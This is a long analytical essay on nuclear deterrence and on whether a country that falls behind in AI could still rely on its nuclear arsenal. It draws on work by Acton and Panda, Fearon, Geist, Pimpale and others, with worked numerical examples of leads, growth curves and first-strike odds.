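The dispute is now about whether the United States should build more warheads. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) describe two schools of thought. One holds that the United States must be able to destroy enough enemy weapons to limit the damage in a nuclear war, or its allies will not believe that it would fight one for them. On this view, more enemy targets require more American warheads, and planners generally assign two to each missile silo. The other school thinks China and Russia can always keep enough weapons safe to do catastrophic damage, so pursuing an advantage only starts an arms race.

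Acton and Panda decline to choose between the schools. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in more than eighty years, and few crises could plausibly have led to its use. They point out that of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States and Russia have pursued counterforce capabilities. They also doubt that the United States could gain a lasting advantage, even if one would be useful. American factories have recently made fewer than ten plutonium warhead cores a year, against a goal of 80, and China and Russia would respond to any build-up.

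*Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (Lyons, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues against minimal nuclear postures. Lyons, a US Air Force officer, asks whether American forces could deter Russia and China at the same time, reassure allies in Europe and Asia, and cope if new weapons arrive late. He argues that minimal deterrence fails this test because it offers retaliation but few limited options for a regional war. He considers even a moderately enlarged force only a minimum. He wants planning for 288 of the new B-21 bombers, compared with the stated minimum of 100, and says the aim is depth rather than superiority for its own sake.

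Acton and Panda are unpersuaded by calls for additional limited nuclear options. If allies doubt that a president would use the weapons he has, giving him more won't reassure them. But Lyons is right that a force can be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another. His argument concerns a country that has promised to defend more than thirty others, and it hardly applies to one that wants only to protect itself. France is moving slightly from protecting only itself towards defending others too, which may raise the number of warheads it thinks it needs.

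### Why China is building more

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 by Zhang's figure, or a little over 200 by the Pentagon's, and now has about 620. Since 2020 it has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields. Its government says it still keeps its forces at the minimum level national security requires, but Kristensen and colleagues observe that it has never defined that minimum.

Zhang thinks China kept the same standard but faced a different adversary. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main rival, and a force built to hit Soviet cities was nearly irrelevant to deterring it. American counterforce and missile defences also threatened the few weapons that could reach American territory. Goldstein's *Raising the Minimum* (2022) likewise attributes the build-up partly to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine, and says that China isn't seeking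 numerical superiority.

Satellites can find China's 320 silos, but attacking them with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed, and the attacker would have to aim at empty silos as well as full ones. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, the figure Lieber and Press use, about 13 silos would survive. The United States also has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles. If each surviving silo launched one warhead and the United States fired four interceptors at each, it could engage 11 of the 13. The interceptors have often missed in tests, and China also has mobile missiles and submarines, so this isn't a forecast. But it suggests why a cautious Chinese planner might find even 320 silos inadequate, and why China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack.

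This explanation does not fit easily with the judgement of Kristensen and colleagues that China's mobile launchers, dispersed in tunnels across vast mountain areas, already make it impossible for any enemy to prevent some retaliation. If they are right, China needed more warheads only if it thought some retaliation was not enough, either because of missile defences or because it wanted more than bare survival.

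The second explanation for China's build-up is leverage. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States*, argue that Beijing wants political and psychological effects on its adversaries more than the ability to win a nuclear exchange. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the China specialist Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. A stronger force would undermine American confidence. It would also give China more options in a conflict over Taiwan, according to CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), which nonetheless finds that China still appears to follow its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

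These two explanations are hard to separate because the same missiles serve both purposes. A force that the United States can't destroy protects China from nuclear attack, and it also makes an American president more cautious about defending Taiwan. Low-yield weapons for regional use would be better evidence that China wants leverage, since retaliating against cities doesn't require them. The Pentagon says China is probably pursuing warheads below 10 kilotons. But China still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda don't believe it has put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new silos, though it has the technology.

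Status is the explanation with the least evidence. We would expect a government seeking prestige to advertise its arsenal and perhaps aim for parity. China did display new nuclear missiles at its September 2025 military parade, but it has barely acknowledged the silo fields, and Acton and Panda note that it doesn't emphasise the expansion. Its influence rests on its economy and conventional forces.

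The need for a more secure second strike best explains when the build-up began and what China has built, and a wish for leverage probably helps explain its scale. It is hard to be confident about more than that, because Zhao reports that many senior Chinese officials don't know the government's nuclear strategy themselves. Forecasts of the arsenal's size are also uncertain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it found that growth slowed in 2025. In 1984 American intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 by 1994, several times the number it had even in 2019.

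### A threshold that moves

The French defence ministry gives improving enemy defences as one reason for the increase in France's arsenal, and Zhang attributes the increase in China's mainly to American counterforce and missile defences. Both explanations concern what an enemy can do to a country's weapons rather than how many weapons the enemy has.

The country in the earlier example must own 250 warheads to land 100, because half survive an attack and four-fifths of those get through. If better enemy sensors and interceptors halve both shares, it needs 1,000. The enemy can do this without adding any warheads, although extra warheads may help it destroy more of the country's weapons before launch. As either share approaches zero, the required number grows without limit, and the country has to find a better hiding place or a different kind of missile.

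So far the smaller powers have usually been able to afford to adapt as their rivals' technology improved. Acton and Panda note that the United States has had to plan on several interceptors for each incoming warhead, which makes adding warheads far cheaper than stopping them. New submarines and mobile launchers cost more, but a country doesn't have to match its rival's whole arsenal. The smaller powers could not count on keeping up with a rival whose technology improved faster than anyone could adapt.

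Even a force safely above the threshold protects against some dangers much better than others. Its threat of retaliation is most believable when the country's survival is at stake, because the government might then have little left to lose. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, although Pakistan has about 170 warheads. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional.

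A larger arsenal wouldn't necessarily have helped. Russia has more warheads than any other country, but Ukrainian troops still seized part of its Kursk region. Threats can also come from allies. In 1956 Britain, which had tested its first bomb four years earlier, invaded Egypt with France and Israel to recover control of the Suez Canal. It withdrew largely because the United States refused to support the pound, a problem that more bombs couldn't have solved.

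## Why might falling behind in AI be worse than having fewer warheads?

Unlike warheads, AI systems can do some of the research that produces better versions of themselves. A country slightly ahead in AI could therefore use its lead to pull further ahead. The leader's technology would then improve faster than its rival could adapt, a problem that Britain, France and China have so far mostly avoided.

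The argument that falling behind in AI would end in domination has four steps. First, AI speeds up AI research. Second, faster research turns a small lead into a large one. Third, the large lead brings better weapons and a bigger economy. Fourth, the leader uses these to impose its will on everyone else, including nuclear powers, without being destroyed in return. The evidence for the first step is now fairly strong, but any of the later steps could still fail.

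### The case for dominance

The argument takes its vocabulary, including the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the book, Bostrom expected progress to speed up sharply once AI did most of the work of improving itself. He thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out decades. A faster transition makes it more likely that one project will complete it before the next one starts.

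Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this idea to the United States and China in 2024, in essays that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main historical comparison was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, routed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

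The Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army, but it offers little evidence about a nuclear power, because Iraq could not destroy American cities. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence too, by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by mass-producing interceptors.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and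 falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

AI must be speeding up research work by much more than the overall figure. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly supply, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. So doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than twice as much research work.

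People still direct the research that AI agents do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human labour in August 2026. But in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. High-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' output.

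The public record also gives some reason for doubt. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a chess engine and a contest to train a small language model quickly. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, so the data from inside Anthropic is probably better evidence about the leading companies. Still, a doubled pace is far short of an explosion. It makes a six-month lead worth what a one-year lead used to be.

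An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic study, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Each advance makes AI better at research, but it also uses up an idea that nobody can discover again.

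Tadepalli (2026) estimates the outcome of this contest in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, AI can improve by learning to do more kinds of research task and by doing more work with each chip. Neither is enough alone, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if AI only becomes more efficient, and the same chips have to cover more work if it only learns new tasks.

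For each of two kinds of improvement, new tasks and efficiency, let *r* be how many times the research capacity it allows doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1 for both, growth accelerates even without new chips or people. If either is below 1, growth eventually slows. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are uncertain, and either true value could be below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations.

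Those odds are close to even, and the model leaves out factors that could raise or lower them. It doesn't account for a possible shortage of chips for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also holds the number of chips and researchers fixed. Companies are adding both, so progress could keep speeding up for a while even if the conditions for an explosion aren't met.

### Six months behind on three growth curves

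How much a lead matters depends on both its length and the shape of growth. Suppose the follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, six months later.

If capability doubles every year, a leader with a constant six-month lead is always about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival, even as the absolute gap between them grows.

Now suppose growth accelerates so that capability equals 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years left until some limit date. The follower has half a year more to go, so its capability is 1/(*T* + 0.5), and the leader is ahead by a factor of

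(*T* + 0.5) / *T* = 1 + 0.5/*T*

Two years before the limit date, this is 1.25, less than in the first case. It rises to 2 at six months before the date and 6 at about five weeks before, although the follower is no further behind in time.

In the third case, usefulness levels off, as it does with warheads. Suppose the leader starts from zero three years before the same date, and each year closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling. The leader is well ahead at first, but the gap soon becomes too small to matter.

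| Time left to the limit date | Capability doubles yearly | Growth accelerates | Usefulness levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| About five weeks | 1.4 | 6 | 1.07 |

Minimal deterrence works because nuclear weapons follow something like the last column. People who expect the winner of an AI race to take everything assume that AI follows the middle column. Early on, that column looks the least alarming of the three, so a government can't tell from a small gap today which column it is in.

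In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that capability could become infinite on the limit date only if the time each AI system takes to produce its successor shrank towards zero. That is unlikely, because steps such as training a new model take some minimum time. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a steady but much faster rate of doubling, and finally level off.

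Even steady doubling can produce large gaps. If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer with a six-month lead is 2 to the power 6/*d* times as capable as its rival. The leader is 4 times as capable if doubling takes three months, and 64 times as capable if it takes one. Ord therefore warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

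But when growth levels off, the follower catches up. If the accelerating curve in the table stopped five weeks before the limit date, the leader would be six times ahead at that point. It would be 3.5 times ahead three months later, and the two would be equal after six months. A lead therefore keeps widening only while growth lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger belief, that once AI automates its own research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". A leader that wanted permanent dominance would have to use those six months to stop the follower from catching up.

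The assumption of a constant lag may be wrong. A follower with fewer chips would take longer over each step and fall further behind, while one that could learn from the leader's published results, or train its own model on answers from the leader's model, would close the gap.

### How far ahead is far enough?

A country whose AI is six times as capable is not six times as strong, and even "six times as capable" may not mean much. Ord points out that measures of intelligence have no natural units. Chess ratings, for instance, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player with six times another's strength on the basic scale should win about six of every seven decisive games, but the two players' ratings might be 2,311 and 2,000, a difference of only 16 per cent. Both comparisons are correct, but neither shows what would happen if the weaker player started with an extra queen.

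Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner could lose an unbalanced game, and international politics is full of imbalances. A country can have more soldiers, more factories, better geography or a few hundred nuclear warheads.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar point to challenge the argument for dominance. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level *N*, AI will dominate everyone whose AI is weaker, including a rival at level *N* − 1. But an AI that could dominate today's world might not dominate one where rivals had AI almost as good. To dominate, the leader might have to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15.

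Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose these numbers only as an illustration, but they show how much the size of the necessary lead matters. If each level is a doubling of capability, capability would have to double every 12 days for a six-month lead to be worth 15 levels. If five levels were enough, it would have to double only every five weeks. On the accelerating curve, the leader would be 15 levels ahead only in the last eight minutes before the limit date.

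This is a strong objection to the idea that whoever gets there first must win. It fits Aschenbrenner's own example, the Gulf War, in which the coalition was decades ahead of Iraq, not one model generation. But it doesn't establish how many levels are enough, and in some contests one may be. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, give the example of a military trap that looks attractive until the victim thinks far enough ahead. If the trap becomes apparent only at the tenth move, a planner that can see nine moves ahead walks into it and one that can see ten does not, so a small advantage in planning decides the outcome.

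A method for breaking codes or finding hidden weapons may be useless until it passes some threshold. The leader in an AI race could therefore have a decisive advantage in one field and hardly any in others. It would probably need several decisive advantages at once to dominate a well-armed rival, and it would need to be confident that none would fail.

### Weapons, factories and growth

Even a large lead in AI is at first only a lead in what computers can work out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast they change the economy. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a laboratory before most of the outside world had changed.

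Armies may change even more slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that countries can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. Someone has to manufacture them, and soldiers have to learn to use them.

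These delays don't automatically cancel a lead. Suppose a country with a six-month lead in AI designs a new weapon that takes three years to get from design to mass production. If its rival also needs three years, the leader still has the weapon six months earlier. But the rival has had three years to notice what is coming, steal the plans or look for a countermeasure. And if the rival has better factories and needs only two years, it will have the weapon six months before the leader.

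Slow procurement can also hurt the defender. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that a decade brings a century's worth of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where the submarine's designers had expected it to be when the vessel retired. A navy can't redesign its submarines that quickly, even with good AI of its own.

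The leader in an AI race could use AI to break into an enemy's computer networks as soon as the AI was good enough, without needing factories to build weapons. Aschenbrenner suggested that hacking alone might shut down a less advanced military. This is the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage, so it best suits a lead of a few months. But the attacker can't easily predict how many systems will stay disabled, or for how long.

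The economic route is much slower. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies of equal size grow by 3 per cent a year before they have advanced AI and by 30 per cent afterwards, the one that makes the change six months earlier ends up about 12 per cent larger. It would need a head start of about three years to become twice as large. A 12 per cent advantage is useful, but countries have lived beside much larger neighbours for centuries.

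Robots could shorten all these delays by building factories that build more robots. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed more slowly than the rest of AI, which makes this less likely in the short term. If it did happen, manufacturing would start to speed up its own growth, as AI research may be doing now, and the six-month lead would matter more in factories too.

### Leads that leak

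The calculations so far assume that the follower does its own research, but it could also steal the leader's AI model. A trained model is a very large file, and whoever copies it gets the result of the leader's research without repeating it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies generally reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to keep out the most capable states. They thought it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months.

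In the accelerating case, a follower with a six-month lag is behind by a factor of six when the limit date is five weeks away. If it has stolen a month-old copy of the leader's model, it is behind by a factor of 1.8. A thief also needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it, so theft helps a close competitor much more than a distant one.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that dominance does not require a sudden jump by a single project. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years could be enough, especially if the leader hoards its discoveries. Either lead equals 30 years of progress at the old speed, about the same as the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. But the argument fails if AI also makes secrets leak ten or more times faster.

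By this measure, a six-month lead would be decisive only if technology as a whole advanced 60 times faster than it used to. At the tenfold speed-up that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses as an example of automated AI research, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. That is a serious disadvantage, but armies have often fought successfully with equipment five years older than the enemy's. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to AI models at one company, and there is no comparable evidence yet that weapons development has sped up.

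It is hard to predict whether a follower could keep up by stealing the leader's models. A leader that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to tighten security and could use its AI to do so, but the follower could also use AI to help with theft. Stolen models would also go out of date faster as progress accelerated, so the follower would have to steal new ones more often, for example every month instead of every year.

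### What the leader would have to do

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage over other states only if it met two conditions. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual improvement with their own programmes. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

The second condition is much harder to meet than being far ahead. In the earlier example, a country with 250 warheads could expect to land 100 of them after suffering a first strike. If the leader's AI cut that number by 90%, an extraordinary technical achievement, ten warheads would still land. To impose its will by force, the leader would have to bring the number close to zero, and be sure it had done so, before the follower caught up.

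## Would nuclear weapons protect a country that fell behind in AI?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will let any country escape nuclear retaliation. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* is a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. If he is right, a nuclear power that comes second in AI might lose wealth and influence, but it would keep its territory and government.

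### Why Fearon expects deterrence to hold

Armies once had to defeat an enemy's forces before they could devastate its population. With nuclear weapons, a country can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and applies it to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today, he writes, North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up despite being vastly richer and having thousands more warheads.

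North Korea's example is weak evidence that nuclear weapons alone keep its regime safe, because the regime also survived for more than fifty years between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. China is its ally, and Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to bombard it with conventional weapons. The example is better evidence that a huge advantage in wealth and weapons isn't enough to make another country obey.

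Fearon says that nuclear weapons turned intense conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, into auctions, which the side willing to accept the most risk wins. Each side bids by raising the danger of nuclear war until the other gives way. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still bid, and if it is defending its own capital, it will probably accept more risk than the attacker. Better AI makes a country stronger on the battlefield, but it helps in the auction only if it reduces what that country would lose in a nuclear war.

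To reduce that loss to almost nothing, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them on the way. Fearon thinks either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, without a realistic test beforehand. If an attack has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has only a 37 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, each step would need to succeed about 99.995 per cent of the time. Spare equipment can make up for breakdowns, but it can't help an attacker who is wrong about how many submarines are at sea.

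The weaker side can also make the attack harder, often without advanced AI. It can build decoys, keep weapons moving, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, and make some choices randomly and in private so that no AI can predict them. If the stronger side had a very good missile defence, the weaker side could deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

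Fearon compares some of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. One person suggests a countermeasure, another imagines an AI that defeats it, and the exchange never ends. Fearon concedes that nuclear weapons might not help if AI could control the minds of an enemy's leaders, though he isn't sure the weapons would then be among anyone's top five problems.

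His argument shows only that an attacker could not be sure an AI-assisted attack would work, not that it would fail. This uncertainty should deter a cautious leader, but it may not deter a reckless one, or one who thinks war is coming anyway.

### Geist on finding hidden forces

AI seems ideally suited to finding every submarine and mobile launcher, because the task requires picking faint patterns out of many images and sensor readings. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That date has passed, and Kristensen and colleagues still think China's mobile launchers guarantee it some retaliation.

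Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that such predictions fail for reasons that better computers won't remove. Lin (2025) explains two of these reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. The first is that some data will be wrong because sensors fail and enemies lie. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and can't get it from the reports alone, because any of them might be false.

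The other reason is the amount of computation. Suppose satellites pick out 30 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are about a billion possible combinations (2^30), and ten more objects would raise the number to about a trillion. New data can rule out many combinations, but a computer has to fit each new report together with all the others. In the hardest cases, the work grows faster than anyone can add computers, and an answer that takes years is useless if the launcher moves every night.

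Lin points out that this result covers only the worst cases, which real battlefields may not present. But the enemy will be trying to create them. Approximate answers can also be far easier to compute than perfect ones. Finding half of the enemy's tanks is useful to a general, but a disarming strike that finds only half of the enemy's missiles is a catastrophe for the attacker, who would face retaliation from the rest.

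Geist also expects AI to help countries deceive their opponents. Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to feed an opponent false signals and images. A country that knows how AI recognises a submarine can use that knowledge to fool the AI. It can also test its tricks against a simulated attack on its own forces, which it knows far better than the attacker does.

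A country well behind in AI might design poor tricks, and a rival's better AI might detect them. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for close competitors. For a distant follower, much depends on whether simple ways of hiding, such as covering roads and building dummy vehicles, keep working.

### Pimpale's case that AI makes an attack affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of a disarming attack has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have. Such an attack would need surveillance, precise weapons and missile defences on a scale that no country has been able to afford. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without superintelligence or better robots.

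He explains the consequences with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cuts the leader's price to $100,000 while its rival still pays $1 million per missile, the leader can win by building more than its rival. Past arms races became painful for both sides, which gave both a reason to stop, but in this one the leader would have less and less reason to stop.

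A tenfold cut would be hard to achieve, though. To show that aerospace companies spend most of their money on intellectual work, Pimpale uses the accounts of two satellite-launch firms. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching things the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, the cost of making and launching things would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that is possible, because this cost includes plenty of desk work and the price of parts reflects suppliers' research too, but most of the remaining savings would have to come from manufacturing itself.

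At Pimpale's prices, the leader spends less than its rival if it needs fewer than ten interceptors for each missile. That might be realistic for interceptors on the ground, but those in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world, so a defence needs many more of them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost at least $160 million. The same interceptors could cover launches elsewhere, but not a second missile launched beside the first. If only one in 20 of the rival's missiles survived an attack, the rival could still add that second missile to its retaliation by building 20 more for $20 million.

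Pimpale's best argument is that a missile defence wouldn't have to work alone. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he accepts that defending against a full arsenal will probably remain implausible, but thinks a defence could work against the few dozen missiles left after a first strike. The table below shows how a first strike and a missile defence multiply each other's effects. It assumes that the victim starts with 300 warheads and launches all that survive, and that the defence succeeds or fails against each one separately.

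| Share destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Chance that at least one arrives if the defence stops 90% | Chance that at least one arrives if the defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 95% | 15 | 79% | 14% |
| 99% | 3 | 27% | 3% |

Without a defence, at least one warhead gets through in every row of the table. A defence that stops 99 per cent of warheads still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing a city if the first strike is mediocre. A superb first strike and a superb defence reduce that chance to 3 per cent, which some leaders might accept. However, they would have to know in advance how effective both would be, and that depends on the enemy.

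### Can simulation replace testing?

Fearon's case would weaken if AI could simulate an attack so accurately that planners no longer needed to rehearse it. This is plausible because the United States already relies on simulation for its warheads. It last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and has since used computer models and component tests to confirm that its warheads work, and most people believe they do.

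But American scientists designed those warheads and can check their models against more than a thousand past explosions. Someone planning a disarming strike has no past strikes to check against. By the usual statistical rule, the planner would need 59 successful trials in a row to be 95 per cent confident that an attack works at least 95 per cent of the time.

Better computing doesn't remove the uncertainty about an attack if the simulation leaves something out. Suppose the simulation gives an attack a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has something the planners don't know about, such as a hidden launcher, that would make the attack fail. The true chance of success is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. Refining the simulation until it shows 99.99 per cent raises the true figure only to about 90 per cent. To do better, the leading country has to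 learn more about the enemy. Fearon adds that it would be very hard to tell whether a forecast about an event with no precedents had improved or become more misleading.

AI could also help with espionage, and some parts of an attack are easier to check than others. A navy can check its predictions about another country's submarines over months of peace, but it can't check in the same way whether it could destroy them all at once, along with all the country's forces on land, or what the survivors would do. The difficulty of testing therefore protects a country more against attack than against having its forces found, and a country that knows they are visible may not feel secure.

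### Fifteen warheads out of 300

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they say that nuclear deterrence will probably survive but that fast progress in AI could create dangerous periods of weakness. Winter-Levy doesn't go as far as Geist, who thinks some of the search problems may be impossible for any computer to solve.

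According to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the surviving 5 per cent could still do vast damage to the United States. If the arsenal had 300 warheads, the attacker could count on 15 surviving. An attack with a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 is different, because the attacker would usually escape retaliation.

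The value of an imperfect strike depends on the dispute over limiting damage that Acton and Panda describe. Winter-Levy says US policy has long favoured limiting damage, while the dominant academic view is that even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, sees the appeal of limiting damage, because an attack with 300 weapons is very different from one with five.

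Whether that difference could justify an attack depends on what the leader thinks will happen if it waits. In peacetime, a leader that does nothing expects no warheads to land on it. Attacking would expose it to 15, so even an attack that destroys 95 per cent of the enemy's warheads would be a very bad way to conquer a country. In a crisis, the leader may fear that the enemy is about to launch all 300. If it puts the chance of that at *q*, it can expect 300 × *q* warheads if it waits and 15 if it attacks, so attacking looks better once *q* is above 5 per cent. This calculation ignores the people the attack would kill in the other country and the chance of ending the crisis by negotiation, but frightened governments have ignored both before.

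An AI lead could make nuclear war more likely without making conquest possible. Fearon thinks a first strike is more likely to come from fear on both sides in a crisis than from a deliberate plan. Rendall and colleagues note that states might be quick to fire if they believe an enemy can disarm them, even if that belief is wrong.

Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not act. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to moral limits and to the public's likely reaction. That restraint is reassuring, but it is a single case, and the United States wasn't facing a rival that might soon have superintelligence.

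### Invention against adaptation

As Winter-Levy points out, the disagreement depends on whether progress in AI becomes a military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. Fearon expects adaptation to keep up, while Pimpale expects the leading country to respond to each countermeasure before the lagging country can produce the next.

How well nuclear weapons would protect the follower depends heavily on when it notices the leader's progress. Suppose the leader needs four years to build a missile defence, and the follower sees it after one. If the follower needs two years to build more missiles and decoys, it finishes a year before the defence is ready and is never exposed. Now suppose the leader only improves the software that analyses images it already collects, a change no satellite could see. If the follower finds out a year after the software starts working and then needs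 two years to respond, it is exposed for three years.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival, which would give the rival some warning. Missile defence alone would take three to five years, and the leading country could not hide it. But this period may start earlier than he assumed. He expected AI to handle programming tasks of several days in the early 2030s, and OpenAI's agents were already completing some tasks of four to eight hours in 2026.

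Submarines take much longer to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. But a country can answer some threats faster. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting and building dummy launchers, which could take only months. A country is safe if at least one adequate response is ready in time, even if the others would take longer.

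The leader can adapt too. Suppose the follower introduces a new way of hiding its launchers every 18 months, and the leader takes six months to learn to see through each one. The launchers are then exposed for 12 months out of every 18. If the follower also has submarines and bombers that are exposed just as often, but independently, all three are exposed at once only about 30 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). The leader would still have to recognise that moment and be ready to act on it. But a single breakthrough that exposed all three would remove the protection of having separate forces.

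The Cold War is a partial test of this question. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes very good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and to change how it used them. Winter-Levy says this never let the United States disarm its enemy. The Soviet Union also had other kinds of nuclear weapons, so a long advantage against its submarines wasn't enough.

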